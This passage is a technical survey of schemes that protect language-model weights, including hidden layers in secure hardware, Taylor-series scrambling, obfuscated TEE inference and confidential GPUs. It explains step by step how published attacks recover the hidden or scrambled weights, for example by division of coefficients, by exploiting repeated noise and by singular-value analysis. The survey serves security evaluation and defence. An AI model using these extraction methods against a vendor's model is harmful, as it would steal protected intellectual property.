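Hiding only the last layer of a language model clearly doesn't protect it, because an attacker still has the layers that do most of the processing and can train a new last layer with little compute. Hiding only the first two layers of an 80-layer model may work as well as hiding all 80, but this is much less clear.

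### The theorem about depth

Huang and colleagues support their choice of layers with a theorem about a simplified transformer. Its layers have attention but no MLPs, the matrices that control the attention have bounded size, and the model is infinitely deep. The attacker has copied every layer perfectly except one, whose weights have some random error after training. According to the theorem, there is a critical depth, a fraction α* of the way up the model. If the faulty layer is below that depth, the output almost surely has rank one, which in this setting means every token ends up with the same vector and the copy is useless. If the faulty layer is above it, some models avoid this collapse on at least some inputs.

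The proof compares two growth rates. The component that all the tokens' vectors share doubles at every layer, while the differences between tokens grow by a factor of at most 1 + β, where β is less than 1 and depends on the bound on the weights. An error near the bottom feeds into the shared component early and has many layers in which to double, until it drowns out the differences. The two rates balance at

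α* = 1 − log₂(1 + β)

With β = 0.5, for example, the critical depth is about 42% of the way up.

But the same two rates apply to the original weights. Almost any input starts with some shared component, so in this idealised setting the undamaged model would also eventually give every token the same vector. Real models have MLPs and a limited number of layers, and they don't collapse like this. The theorem offers the intuition that early errors have longer to grow, but it doesn't distinguish a faulty copy from a working original, so the argument for hiding the first layers has to rest on the experiments.

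Experiments by Huang and colleagues show that the position of the hidden layer affects protection, but the pattern differs from model to model, so a vendor would have to test each new one. They hid one layer of Llama2-7B at a time and ran the FT-all attack on each version. The copy failed when the hidden layer was anywhere in roughly the first fourteen of 32. After that it improved steadily, reaching 51% of the original's performance with the 21st layer hidden and 86% with the 31st. (These figures use a different averaging method, under which a copy that fails completely still scores about 31%.) In Mistral-7B the change came at about layer 24. In Phi-2 and Phi-1.5 only hiding the first pair of layers gave full protection, and in the much smaller OPT-350M hiding the middle layers protected best.

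An attacker who wants one particular skill may also do much better than the average suggests. With the 17th layer of Llama2-7B hidden, the copy reached only 37% overall, not far above total failure. But it scored 43.2 on MMLU, against 45.8 for the original, while solving none of a set of school mathematics problems. Half of the attack data came from MMLU's own training questions, which probably explains the difference between the two results.

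### Choosing how many layers to hide

Running a full attack on every possible choice of layers would be expensive, so SOLID uses a shortcut called distillation difficulty:

DD(I) = E[L(θ₀(I))]

Here θ₀(I) is the model with random numbers in place of the closed layers, before any training, and L is its average loss at predicting text. The vendor randomises the first layer and measures the loss, then does the same with the first two layers, and so on, until the loss reaches 95% of its value with every layer randomised. The measurement needs only about 1,500 examples and no training.

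Randomising only the first layer of Llama2-7B harms its predictions almost as much as randomising the whole model. The loss is about 11.1, compared with 11.2 for the whole model and 3.1 for the second-to-last layer alone. Choosing evenly among Llama2's 32,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.4, so the model with a random first layer predicts text worse than chance.

The shortcut assumes that training barely changes the weights of a very large network, so the loss before the attack should predict the loss afterwards. The loss before the attack did predict the outcome well in the larger models. Its correlation with the distillation ratio was between −0.80 and −0.98 in Llama2-7B, depending on the type of benchmark, but was weak in OPT-350M.

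The score, though, measures how bad the attacker's starting point is, assuming the attacker starts from random numbers. A different starting point would have a different loss, and the score does not indicate how an attack from there would turn out.

### Why the scores stop near 22%

A copy that has learned nothing still gets about 22%, because many of the benchmarks are multiple choice. PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, offers two answers to each question. The original Llama2-70B scores 80.7 on it and the failed copy scores 50.5, a ratio of 63%, even though the copy does no better than random guessing. On tests with four answers, such as MMLU, the failed copy scores about 23 and the original 63. On tests that require a written answer, including general-knowledge questions, programming and mathematics, the failed copy scores zero or very close to it.

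If the copy guessed at random on the eight multiple-choice tests and scored zero on everything else, its average ratio would be about 23%. All the low figures for Llama2-70B in the table are within about a percentage point of that.

The copy made by attacking the model under SOLID scored 21.9%, and the copy of the fully hidden model scored 22.8%. Neither copy works, so both attacks failed, but the similar scores don't show that the attacks were equally far from succeeding.

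The attack on the fully hidden model was also bound to fail. The attacker had to train a 70-billion-parameter model from random weights on 51,000 examples of at most 512 tokens each, or at most 26 million tokens in total. The attacker went through the examples three times, updating the weights about 1,200 times. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens. Nobody would expect so little training to produce a working model, so being "as safe as hiding everything" is an easy standard to meet. Even the attack with 500,000 examples used at most 256 million tokens, about a hundredth of one per cent of Meta's total.

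Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue more generally that such results depend on the assumed attacker. They propose stating how many queries the attacker can make, how much other data the attacker has, and what the interface returns. In their case study of a defence that alters a model's output, whether the defence counted as effective changed with these assumptions. By this standard, Huang and colleagues tested a very well-informed attacker with very little data. That may be the right attacker for a vendor worried about a careless employee at a hospital, but a rival company could afford thousands of times more training.

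### A better starting point

The failure of the SEM attack is the best evidence for SOLID. The attacker can see what goes into the hidden layers and what comes out, and has to imitate only two layers. The outsider who rebuilt ByteDance's missing speech encoder had a similar task. Huang and colleagues gave this attack 30 passes over the data, about 48,000 updates, and the copy still scored at chance. Small errors in the first two layers may grow as they pass through the next 78, much as the theorem suggests. But Huang and colleagues ran their three attacks separately. A real attacker would more likely combine them, first training the new layers on the vectors and then tuning the whole model to correct the remaining errors.

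An experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that the starting point matters more than the number of missing weights. When they hid about 160 million of the roughly 200 million parameters in the first layer of Llama2-7B, the attacker's copy reached 55% of the original's performance. When they hid the remaining 40 million as well, leaving the attacker with a completely random layer, performance fell to the level of total failure. It is more likely that training needs a partly correct layer to improve on than that the last fifth of the layer holds nearly all the difficulty.

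An attacker can sometimes get a mostly correct copy of a hidden layer from a related model. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2023 on image classifiers that vendors had made by fine-tuning public models on private data and then hiding some of the layers. The attacker took the same public model, copied in the vendor's open layers, and kept the public model's layers in place of the hidden ones. The attacker then completed the copy by training it briefly on the vendor model's answers, using fewer queries than 1% of the number of examples in the original training data.

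Hiding the first layers gave little protection. With nothing hidden, the attacker's copy was on average 4.28 times as accurate as it would have been with the whole model hidden. Hiding the first layers lowered that figure to 4.03, and hiding only the last layer lowered it to 3.92. In one of the twelve tests, the copy classified 93.9% of images correctly with the first four layers hidden, compared with 95.9% with nothing hidden and 19.9% with everything hidden.

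These were small image models, so the result may not carry over fully to language models. But the reason for it also applies to other kinds of model, because fine-tuning changes every layer only a little, which leaves the public version of a hidden layer close to the private one. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes an attack that similarly uses a public starting model to recover weights the vendor has disguised.

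SOLID's main test case is the chat version of Llama2-70B, which Meta made by fine-tuning a base model that it also published. An attacker could fill the first two layers with the base model's weights instead of random numbers. Huang and colleagues did not try this, but it would probably work very well. The attack can't be used against a model that was trained from scratch and never released in any form. It is a serious problem for the many companies that build their products by fine-tuning someone else's open model, and for a vendor that has published an earlier version of its own.

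There seems to be no published attack on SOLID itself. Later work has attacked similar designs that run part of the computation in secure hardware and disguise the rest. For example, *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports recovering the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes.

### Evidence from layer pruning

Engineers who want to make models smaller and faster often delete whole layers, a practice called layer pruning. They have become good at repairing the resulting damage, sometimes with very little compute. This suggests that withholding a few layers may not protect a model well.

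In *PRUNE & COMP*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed five of the 32 layers of LLaMA-3-8B and kept 93% of its performance on question answering without retraining. They noticed that each layer makes the vectors passing through it larger, so deleting one leaves the next layer with input that is too small. Multiplying the vectors by a single number for each deleted layer corrects much of the problem.

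Yun, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Ghosted Layers*, use a more powerful patch. They run the intact model on a small sample of text and record the vectors entering the layers they plan to remove (X) and the vectors leaving them (Y). They then find the matrix M that makes

‖XM − (Y − X)‖²

as small as possible. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution. In the pruned model, each vector x arriving at the gap becomes x + xM, which approximates what the missing layers would have done to it. The sample can be as small as 32 passages of 2,048 tokens.

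Removing seven of LLaMA-3.1-8B's 32 layers, which hold about 1.5 billion parameters, lowered its average score on nine tests from 67.8 to 42.6. A patch consisting of one matrix with 17 million entries raised the score to 60.0. With eleven layers removed, the patched model scored 53.9. All nine tests are multiple choice, and guessing would score about 36, so the raw scores understate how much the patched models lost. The tests also leave out programming and solving mathematics problems, the first abilities to disappear in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

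Pruning research does not show that SOLID's hidden layers are as easy to replace as pruned layers, because people who prune models choose the layers that the model can best do without, and these are rarely the first ones. Two of the five selection methods that Chen and colleagues tested never remove the first four layers or the last two, because doing so causes severe damage. Chen and colleagues also found that the largest jump in the size of the vectors, more than 70% in a single layer, comes early in the model. The pruning research agrees with Huang and colleagues that the first layers matter a great deal.

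A layer can be essential and still be easy to rebuild. The last two layers are on the same protected list as the first four, yet Huang and colleagues' own attacker rebuilt the last layer with 51,000 examples. The pruning results therefore don't show whether the first layers are hard to replace. They only rule out the simplest attack, which is to run the model without the closed layers.

A better attack might use the patch of Yun and colleagues, which requires the vectors on both sides of the gap. An outsider normally wouldn't have these for a hidden block in the middle of a closed model, but an attacker on SOLID would, because SOLID hides only transformer layers. The embedding table that supplies their input is open, and their output passes to the open layers above. With both sets of vectors, the attacker could compute M in minutes.

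The patched model would probably not work well by itself. The patch treats each token separately, and at the bottom of the model a token's vector contains no information yet about its neighbours. A patch there would act as a new embedding table and would not mix information between tokens as the first attention blocks do. It should still be a much better starting point for training than random numbers. The experiment would take little compute and would be a better test of SOLID's security than enlarging the attack set again.

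### What the customer gets and what the vendor keeps

The open part of a SOLID model is useless alone, since no input can reach its layers without passing through the hidden ones. With the secure device attached, the model is complete and the customer can adapt it almost as well as a fully open one. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the open layers of Llama2-70B for six subjects. On legal questions the model scored 93.9, compared with 94.2 when they tuned every layer and 79.6 before tuning. On programming it scored 44.0, compared with 44.6 when they tuned every layer and 24.9 before tuning.

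Hiding more layers quickly reduces the gain from tuning in some models. Llama2-7B scored 29.0 on mathematics after tuning with one layer hidden but 21.8 with five hidden, barely above its score of 20.2 before tuning. A vendor who distrusts the security results and hides more layers may therefore lose the tuning gains that customers are paying for.

The customer's data also stays on the customer's premises, which is the main advantage over split deployment, where some layers run on the vendor's servers. There is also no internet delay for each token. However, because the model runs on the customer's premises, the vendor cannot see how the customer uses it or refuse a request. The vendor could in principle program the secure device to stop working when a licence expires, although Huang and colleagues do not describe such a feature.

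This is a poor design for preventing misuse. Huang and colleagues say one reason for vendors to keep some layers closed is the danger that people with open weights will get round a model's safety measures. But a customer who can fine-tune 78 of 80 layers for legal work can very likely fine-tune the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, since the closed layers hinder this no more than they hinder legitimate tuning. They limit the harm only because the altered model still needs the secure device, so the customer can't post a working copy online.

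Hiding the first few layers is more promising as a way to protect property. It would stop an employee who steals a copy of the hard disk, and current evidence suggests it would also stop someone with a few graphics processors and no related model to start from. That may be enough for a vendor selling to hospitals. If the model is worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a competitor, the vendor should want evidence that the protection holds against an attacker with a good starting model and a large training budget. Huang and colleagues tested neither condition.

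## Weights handed over in scrambled form

SOLID hides a few layers of a language model and leaves the rest readable. Other schemes give the user every layer but scramble the weights, so the model still runs but the file does not contain the original weights. Their designers mainly want to protect ownership, and some also hope to limit misuse. The scrambling has to be simple enough for the model to run at a reasonable speed, and attackers have repeatedly undone scrambling that simple.

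### TaylorMLP

Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Taylor Unswift*, proposed TaylorMLP, which scrambles the second half of a model's MLP blocks. An MLP block multiplies the incoming vector by a first matrix to get a longer list of numbers. It adds a learned constant, called a bias, to each number and passes the result through a fixed curve, the activation function. A second matrix combines the results into the output. If z is one number in the list, b its bias and w one weight in the second matrix, together they contribute

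w × Act(z + b)

to one number in the output. TaylorMLP hides w and b.

It does this with a Taylor series, a polynomial that approximates a smooth curve near a chosen point. The coefficients come from the curve's height at that point, its slope, the rate at which the slope changes, and so on. Wang and colleagues choose a point z₀ in the middle of the range that z covers on a large collection of text. For each weight, the developer publishes the coefficients

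Θₙ = w × Act⁽ⁿ⁾(z₀ + b) / n!  for n = 0, 1, …, N

where Act⁽ⁿ⁾ is the nth derivative of the activation function. The user's computer then calculates

Θ₀ + Θ₁(z − z₀) + Θ₂(z − z₀)² + … + Θ_N(z − z₀)ᴺ

which comes close to the original value without using w or b directly. The developer also publishes z₀, the first matrix and the attention blocks. In Llama-3-8B, the scrambling covers 1.31 billion weights.

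Extra coefficients make the model more accurate but slower. With only the first coefficient, Llama-3-8B's average score on four tests fell from 44.0% to 20.7%. With five coefficients it returned to 44.0%, and each token took 4.3 times as long as in the original model. Mistral-7B and Phi-2 needed nine coefficients and ran 8.7 and 3.9 times slower.

The delay is deliberate. Wang and colleagues imagine a user who tries the slow version on private data and, if it proves useful, applies for the real weights and accepts the developer's terms. A company serving thousands of customers would have good reason to apply, but someone who wants the answer to one dangerous question could wait. The delay therefore protects the developer's ownership much more than it prevents misuse.

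Wang and colleagues also wanted to stop users from fine-tuning the model. They argue that LoRA needs the original weights, which the user doesn't have. This seems to be a mistake, because the attention matrices and the first MLP matrix are public, and a user could attach adapters to those. Training the adapters requires calculating how small changes in their weights affect the output, and the polynomials do not prevent this. Wang and colleagues did not test such an attack.

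Wang and colleagues tested attackers who replaced the hidden weights with random numbers and tried to train them. One attacker fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the test subjects, and its average score fell from 46.1% to 7.8%. That is well below what guessing should give on multiple-choice questions, so the training may have failed for reasons unrelated to the scheme. Another attacker trained a copy of Llama-3-8B to imitate the original's outputs, but the copy answered a prompt by repeating the meaningless word "addCriterion". Neither attacker tried to calculate the hidden weights from the published coefficients, which Wang and colleagues had called infeasible.

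### Defining what secure means

*Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* tests TaylorMLP against formal definitions of security. Cryptographers often define security as a game that no attacker with realistic resources should be able to win, and the paper sets out three such games for released weights.

In the weight-recovery game, the developer trains a model, scrambles it and hands it over. The attacker wins by recovering the original weights to within a small tolerance. In the efficient-inference game, the attacker only has to get the model's answer to a given input with less computation than the released version needs. This game covers schemes such as TaylorMLP that slow the user down on purpose. In the indistinguishability game, the attacker receives two different models trained on the same data, plus a scrambled version of one of them, and has to identify which one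 was scrambled. The scheme is secure if the attacker can do no better than guess.

An attacker who can easily recover the weights can usually win the other two games as well, by running the recovered model or comparing it with the two candidates. Resistance to weight recovery is therefore the weakest of the three guarantees. A secure scheme needs it, but a scheme that has it may still be easy to abuse.

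Indistinguishability is probably too strong a requirement, because a working released model gives the same answers as its original. An attacker with both candidate originals could put one question to all three models and see which candidate agrees with the released model. Any useful scheme would fail this test unless the rules allowed the attacker too little computation to run the models. None of the games covers fine-tuning the scrambled model, so a developer worried about misuse would need another definition.

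### Recovering the weights by division

TaylorMLP fails the weight-recovery game because it publishes several numbers that depend on the same two unknowns. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that the activation function is the cube, Act(x) = x³. Write x for z₀ + b. The second and third coefficients are then

Θ₁ = w × 3x²  and  Θ₂ = w × 3x

Suppose the hidden weight is 2, the hidden bias is 1, and the published z₀ is 4. Then x is 5, and the developer publishes Θ₁ = 150 and Θ₂ = 30. The attacker divides 150 by 30, which cancels out the weight and leaves x = 5. Subtracting z₀ from x gives the bias, 1, and dividing 30 by 3 × 5 gives the weight, 2.

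Real activation functions are more complicated than a cube, so the attacker has to solve for x numerically, but the weight still cancels. Adding more terms to slow the user down also gives the attacker more equations to choose from.

The attack recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the scrambled parameters in six models, counting a parameter as recovered if the error was under 1%. Recovering the smallest model, OPT-125M, took 20 seconds and cost about one US cent. Recovering the largest, Llama2-13B, took nine and a half minutes and cost 22 cents. The attack ran on an ordinary processor with no GPU. The few failures came from values for which the division was numerically unstable. None of the six models was among the three that Wang and colleagues used, but the method also works for the activation functions in those models.

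The attacker ends up with a normal, full-speed model that anyone can fine-tune. Recovering Llama2-7B took a little over five minutes. Wang and colleagues measured the delay for Mistral-7B, which is about the same size. Avoiding that delay would make up for the recovery time after roughly 1,400 tokens, or two to three pages of text.

### Leaving a small secret on the device

TaylorMLP gives users everything they need to run the model. Other schemes withhold a secret by keeping it in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the kind of isolated hardware that SOLID uses for its hidden layers. These schemes are also meant to protect ownership. For example, a phone maker might want its model to run on customers' phones without a competitor buying a phone and copying the weights.

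Because the TEE is slow and an ordinary GPU exposes everything in its memory to the device's owner, the schemes split each large matrix multiplication between them:

1. The TEE scrambles a weight matrix W with a secret key and passes the result to the GPU.
2. The GPU multiplies the input X by the scrambled matrix.
3. The TEE uses the key to turn the GPU's result into the correct answer, XW.

The TEE also handles the lighter steps between multiplications, such as the activation function.

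The obvious way to scramble W is to add a matrix R of random numbers, but this doesn't save the TEE any work. The GPU would receive W + R, from which an attacker could learn practically nothing about W. The GPU would return XW + XR, and the TEE would have to subtract XR to get XW. R is as large as W and has no pattern that would allow a shortcut, so computing XR takes the TEE as much work as computing XW directly.

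A useful scheme therefore has to scramble W in a way that the TEE can undo with little computation. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found that seven published schemes rely on four operations. TransLinkGuard uses permutation, Soter and TSQP use scaling, NNSplitter and another scheme use a sparse mask, and LoRO uses a low-rank mask. ArrowCloak combines three of the four.

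| Operation | Change to the weights | How the TEE undoes it | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Shuffles the columns | Puts the outputs back in order | Every column, intact |
| Scaling | Multiplies each column by a secret number | Divides each output by that number | The direction of every column |
| Sparse mask | Adds secret numbers to a few entries | Subtracts the effect of those entries | Nearly all the entries |
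| Low-rank mask | Adds mixtures of a few secret vectors to the columns | Computes the effect of those few vectors | Everything outside the small space they span |

A secret shuffle can also act as a key that unlocks extra capabilities, but in these schemes it only hides the weights.

Zhou and colleagues prove that repeating or combining these operations in any order always gives a result of the form

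(W + S + L) D Π

where S is a sparse mask, L a low-rank mask, D a scaling and Π a permutation. A designer gains nothing new by adding more rounds of the same four operations. An attack on this general form also covers the simpler schemes.

The "direction" of a column is easiest to see with two numbers. Suppose a column in a public model is (3, 4), and a company's fine-tuning changes it to (3.1, 4). Multiplying it by a secret factor of 10 gives (31, 40). The numbers are now much larger, but the arrow from the origin to (31, 40) points within one degree of the arrow to (3, 4). In a real model each column has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and two unrelated columns rarely point the same way, so an attacker with the public model can compare directions to match each scrambled column to its original.

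### Noise that repeats itself

Some schemes also scramble the data that passes between the TEE and the GPU. In TransLinkGuard, the TEE has to shuffle certain vectors to match the shuffled weights. An attacker who saw a vector before and after shuffling could work out the secret order, so the TEE adds random noise first and subtracts its effect from the GPU's result.

Calculating that effect for fresh noise again requires a full multiplication inside the TEE. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* reports that LLaMA-3 8B took 187 seconds to produce the first token of an answer with fresh noise, and 3.6 seconds with a shortcut. In the shortcut, the TEE prepares a small set of noise vectors in advance, ten in this case, and stores the effect of each. For every new input, it mixes the ten vectors in random proportions and mixes their stored effects in the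 same proportions.

The noise is a new mixture of the stored vectors each time, but it always lies in the ten-dimensional space they span. An attacker who controls the GPU sends the TEE a vector of zeros and gets back only noise. After about ten such requests, the attacker knows the whole space and can remove the noise from anything the TEE returns. The attacker then sends a vector with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, removes the noise, and sees where the 1 has moved. Repeating this for all 14,336 positions in a layer of LLaMA-3 8B gives the complete secret order.

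The attack took about six minutes per layer on the 8B model, so all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. A layer of LLaMA-3 70B took 25 minutes, and a layer of the 405-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1 took 101 minutes. The program used a single processor thread in each case. The recovered 8B model scored 82.34% on a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original, and generated 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version.

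The attack targeted a simulated version of TransLinkGuard with the shortcut added, so it would not work against a product that generated fresh noise. Storing more noise vectors only makes the attack take proportionally longer, and a TEE with 128 megabytes of memory could hold at most about 56 per layer for this model.

A TEE might instead check whether an attacker is sending it false data. Soter does something similar by mixing test questions with known answers into the GPU's work. But if the TEE also builds those questions from ten stored vectors, as Soter does, an attacker can learn to recognise them in much the same way, answer them correctly, and tamper with the rest.

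### ArrowCloak's shared mask

ArrowCloak's designers presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, in the same paper in which they broke earlier schemes by comparing directions. Their remedy was to change the direction of every column. If wᵢ is a column of the private model, the GPU receives

pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

in shuffled order, where pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers that differ from column to column and v is a secret vector that all the columns share. Comparing these columns with a public model no longer works. The TEE can still undo the change cheaply, because it only has to calculate the effect of one vector.

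*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* uses the shared vector to break the scheme. Adding different multiples of v to hundreds of columns spreads them along one line. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds the line along which the columns vary most. In the three models where the researchers measured it, this line was within 0.032 degrees of the true v. The attacker removes the components along this line from both the scrambled and public columns. The remaining parts of matching columns again point in nearly the same direction, so the attacker can pair them, estimate pᵢ and qᵢ for each column, and reverse the scrambling.

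The attack matched 99.92% to 100% of columns in six tests, without access to the running model or any training data. It took 11.5 seconds on BERT-base, a small language model. The original model correctly classified 91.6% of film-review sentences as positive or negative, and the stolen copy 91.9%. They gave the same answer 99.5% of the time. The worst classification result was for an image model, whose accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.8%.

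ArrowCloak's designers had also argued that recovering the weights was as hard as "learning with errors", a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard and use as a basis for encryption. They rewrote their own problem in a form that resembled it, but this doesn't show that ArrowCloak is hard to break, because an easy problem can often be written to look like a hard one. They needed to show the reverse, that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors.

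A designer could strengthen the mask by using many shared vectors instead of one, but the TEE has to calculate the effect of each. With 64 vectors on BERT-base, the TEE's extra work was an eighth of the work of doing all the protected multiplications itself, and the stolen copy still agreed with the original 95.5% of the time. With 256 vectors, the extra work rose to half and agreement fell to 74.4%. Agreement fell to about chance (48.1%) only with 512 vectors, when the TEE was doing as much arithmetic as if it had run the protected layers without the GPU.

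### Collapse and the proposed repair

Zhou and colleagues' own attack, Collapse, works against all four operations together. It exploits the fact that many schemes change the secret key periodically so that an attacker cannot study one scrambled matrix for long. Each change gives the attacker another scrambled version of the same weights. Collapse needs four of these versions, and comparing them reveals information that no single version does.

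The attacker first works out which columns in different versions correspond. Suppose each low-rank mask uses two secret vectors, and the attacker takes 32 columns from each of two versions. If both sets come from the same 32 original columns, the 64 columns span only 36 dimensions, 32 for the originals and two for each mask. Every mismatch adds one dimension. The attacker can match the columns by swapping them and tracking the number of dimensions, without knowing any of the weights.

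Once the columns are aligned, the attacker finds the directions that the masks occupy and subtracts the masks. This leaves the private model with its columns still shuffled and rescaled and a few entries altered by the sparse mask. The attacker then compares the columns with those of the public model that the company fine-tuned. Comparing their directions gives the original order, and comparing their lengths gives the approximate scale. Entries that differ unusually from the public model are probably masked, so the attacker replaces them with the public values. A short round of fine-tuning corrects most of the remaining errors. It uses at most 1% as much data as the company used, and the attacker labels this data by querying the private model.

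Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on four models with between 86 million and 1.54 billion parameters. The stolen copies averaged 90.0% accuracy across ten combinations of model and task when all four operations were used together. An attacker with the complete private weights would have averaged 91.1%, and one with only the public model and the same small dataset would have averaged 62.5%.

The proposed repair for this weakness makes each scrambled column a mixture of two original columns, and each scrambled row a mixture of two original rows, so that no scrambled column corresponds to a single column of the public model. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, before and after this change.

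| Model and task | Public model only | Collapse, four operations | Complete private weights | Collapse, after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, recognising images | 68.4 | 90.6 | 90.4 | 53.4 |
| BERT-Base, logical inference | 45.8 | 83.7 | 84.7 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, positive or negative reviews | 51.2 | 92.4 | 94.1 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, matching questions to answers | 62.1 | 89.8 | 92.0 | 70.8 |
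| Qwen2.5-1.5B, logical inference | 72.4 | 89.3 | 91.4 | 74.7 |

Zhou and colleagues report that, on average, the attacker now does no better than with the public model alone. This average slightly overstates the protection, because tests in which the attack made the copy worse than the public model offset tests in which it still helped. On the film reviews, for example, the attack raised accuracy from 51.2% to 66.9%. An attacker who kept whichever model worked better in each case would average 65.6% over the nine combinations tested, compared with 62.4% for the public model. The repair still removes most of the benefit of the attack.

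The repair is much less certain to survive a new attack. Zhou and colleagues ran Collapse without adapting it to the new scrambling. They leave adapted attacks to future work and say they do not claim universal security. ArrowCloak's designers had shown that their scheme defeated the best attack they knew of, but it was broken about a year later.

The repair adds little to the running time, which was already long. In Zhou and colleagues' prototype, one block of BERT-Base took 903 milliseconds with the repair and 923 with ArrowCloak. The GPU's calculations took about five of those milliseconds, and scrambling, unscrambling and moving data took nearly all the rest. A better-engineered version would surely be faster, though every protected multiplication would still require sending data from the TEE to the GPU and back.

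### How much depends on the public model

Collapse and the attack on ArrowCloak both require the public model that the private one came from. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* reports that when its attack was given an independently trained version of GPT-2, it matched only 0.09% of the columns, and the copy was barely better than guessing. If the right model is public, an attacker can find it without difficulty by trying each candidate of the right size and seeing which one produces clear matches.

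As with SOLID, a developer is at less risk if it trains from scratch and never publishes any version of its model. Without a public model, Collapse could still align the columns and remove the low-rank masks, but the weights would remain shuffled and rescaled. The attack on precomputed noise works without a public model, so the developer would still have to avoid precomputing noise.

A thief's gain also depends on the public model. If a company fine-tuned its model from an open one, most of the model's knowledge was never secret, and the scrambling protects only what the company added. The tests in Collapse measure this reasonably well for classifying text and images. They are less informative for a chatbot, whose owner may have spent heavily on behaviour that a single accuracy score does not capture.

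### Running the whole model in secure hardware

The developer can avoid scrambling by using a GPU that is itself a secure environment. NVIDIA sells server GPUs with this feature, called confidential computing, beginning with the H100. The developer sends encrypted weights, and the hardware decrypts them only inside protected memory, so the GPU works with the real weights.

This should slow the model down much less than the scrambling schemes do. The multiplications run as usual, and the main extra work is encrypting data on its way between the processor and the GPU. The weights are sent once, when the model loads. After that, most of the traffic is prompts and answers, rather than the inputs and outputs of every layer.

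Handing over encrypted weights requires the developer to trust more of the hardware. Before releasing the decryption key, the developer's server requires a signed statement from the machine identifying its chip and the software it is running, a process called attestation. The statement is only as reliable as the chip maker's design, firmware and protection of its signing keys, and a flaw in any of these could expose the complete weights. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier attacks that extracted model weights by disturbing memory chips or monitoring memory and the link to the GPU, though they do not describe any as an attack on a confidential GPU. Such attacks matter more when the model runs on a customer's premises, because the customer can open the machine.

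The developer also keeps more control than with a scrambled model, because it chooses the software that runs alongside the weights. It could include a filter that blocks certain requests, or allow only approved kinds of fine-tuning, without seeing the customer's data. Customers could still collect the model's answers and use them for distillation.

A confidential GPU is probably a better choice than any of the scrambling schemes for a hospital or bank with its own servers, but it does not yet help a phone maker. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* notes that mature support is largely limited to recent NVIDIA server chips, and Zhou and colleagues add that many everyday devices have nothing comparable.

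## Experts and adapters held by different owners

The schemes for hiding layers or scrambling weights are designed for a model that one company owns entirely. Several organisations can also divide ownership from the start, each training a part of the model on data it will not share. A newspaper might contribute its archive to a language model only if the newspaper can withdraw it later.

FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, is a mixture-of-experts model in which each data owner trains one expert on its own machines (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025). Anyone running the model can include that expert or leave it out. The main aim is to respect rights over data, so the design has to be judged first on whether leaving out an expert removes the owner's data.

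### From DEMix to FlexOlmo

*DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of giving each body of text its own expert. Its models had one expert for each of eight sources, including court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments. During training, every token of a court opinion went through the legal expert. When the trained model processes new text, it estimates how closely the text resembles each source and weights the experts accordingly.

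Gururangan and colleagues then removed experts one at a time and measured perplexity, a standard score for how well a model predicts text. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. On court opinions, their smallest model scored 8.9 with the legal expert and 20.9 without it, while a model trained with no court opinions scored 22.7. Averaged over the eight sources, the three figures were 18.2, 28.5 and 30.6, so removing an expert raised perplexity about five-sixths as much as leaving its data out of training.

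The remaining sixth matters to a data owner because DEMix's attention blocks and embeddings were trained on all eight sources. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing an expert therefore doesn't guarantee that the model has forgotten that expert's training data. They did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost ability.

FlexOlmo deals with the shared weights by freezing them before any private data arrives. Training has four steps:

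1. Ai2 trains an ordinary seven-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of public web text.
2. Each data owner downloads this model and copies its MLP blocks. The original blocks become the "public expert" and the copy becomes the owner's expert.
3. The owner trains the copy on 50 billion tokens of its own data and keeps everything else frozen, including the attention blocks and the public expert.
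4. The owner hands over the trained expert, and Ai2 installs it beside the others.

An expert in FlexOlmo is much bigger than one in gpt-oss-120b because it includes an MLP block in each of the 32 layers. The full model has eight experts and 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active for any token. This implies about 4.3 billion parameters per expert.

The experts work together, although they were trained separately, because each was trained alongside the same frozen public expert. During training, an expert's output is useful only if it combines well with the public expert's output and works with the attention blocks in the next layer. Experts that have all adapted to these same components are likely to be compatible with each other. When Shi and colleagues left out this coordinated training in a smaller version with four experts, the average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

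### Routing without joint training

A router normally has to see all the data, since its job is to choose between experts. FlexOlmo's router is a stack of separate vectors, one per expert. If x is a token's vector and rᵢ is the vector for expert i, the expert's score is

sᵢ = rᵢ · x

The model runs the four highest-scoring experts and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those from experts with higher scores. Each owner first sets its rᵢ to the average of numerical summaries of 1,000 of its documents, then adjusts it while training its expert.

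Suppose a token in an algebra problem scores 3.1 for the maths expert, 2.0 for the public expert and 0.4 for the news expert. Removing the news expert means deleting its MLP blocks and its vector. The other two scores stay the same, so the router needs no retraining.

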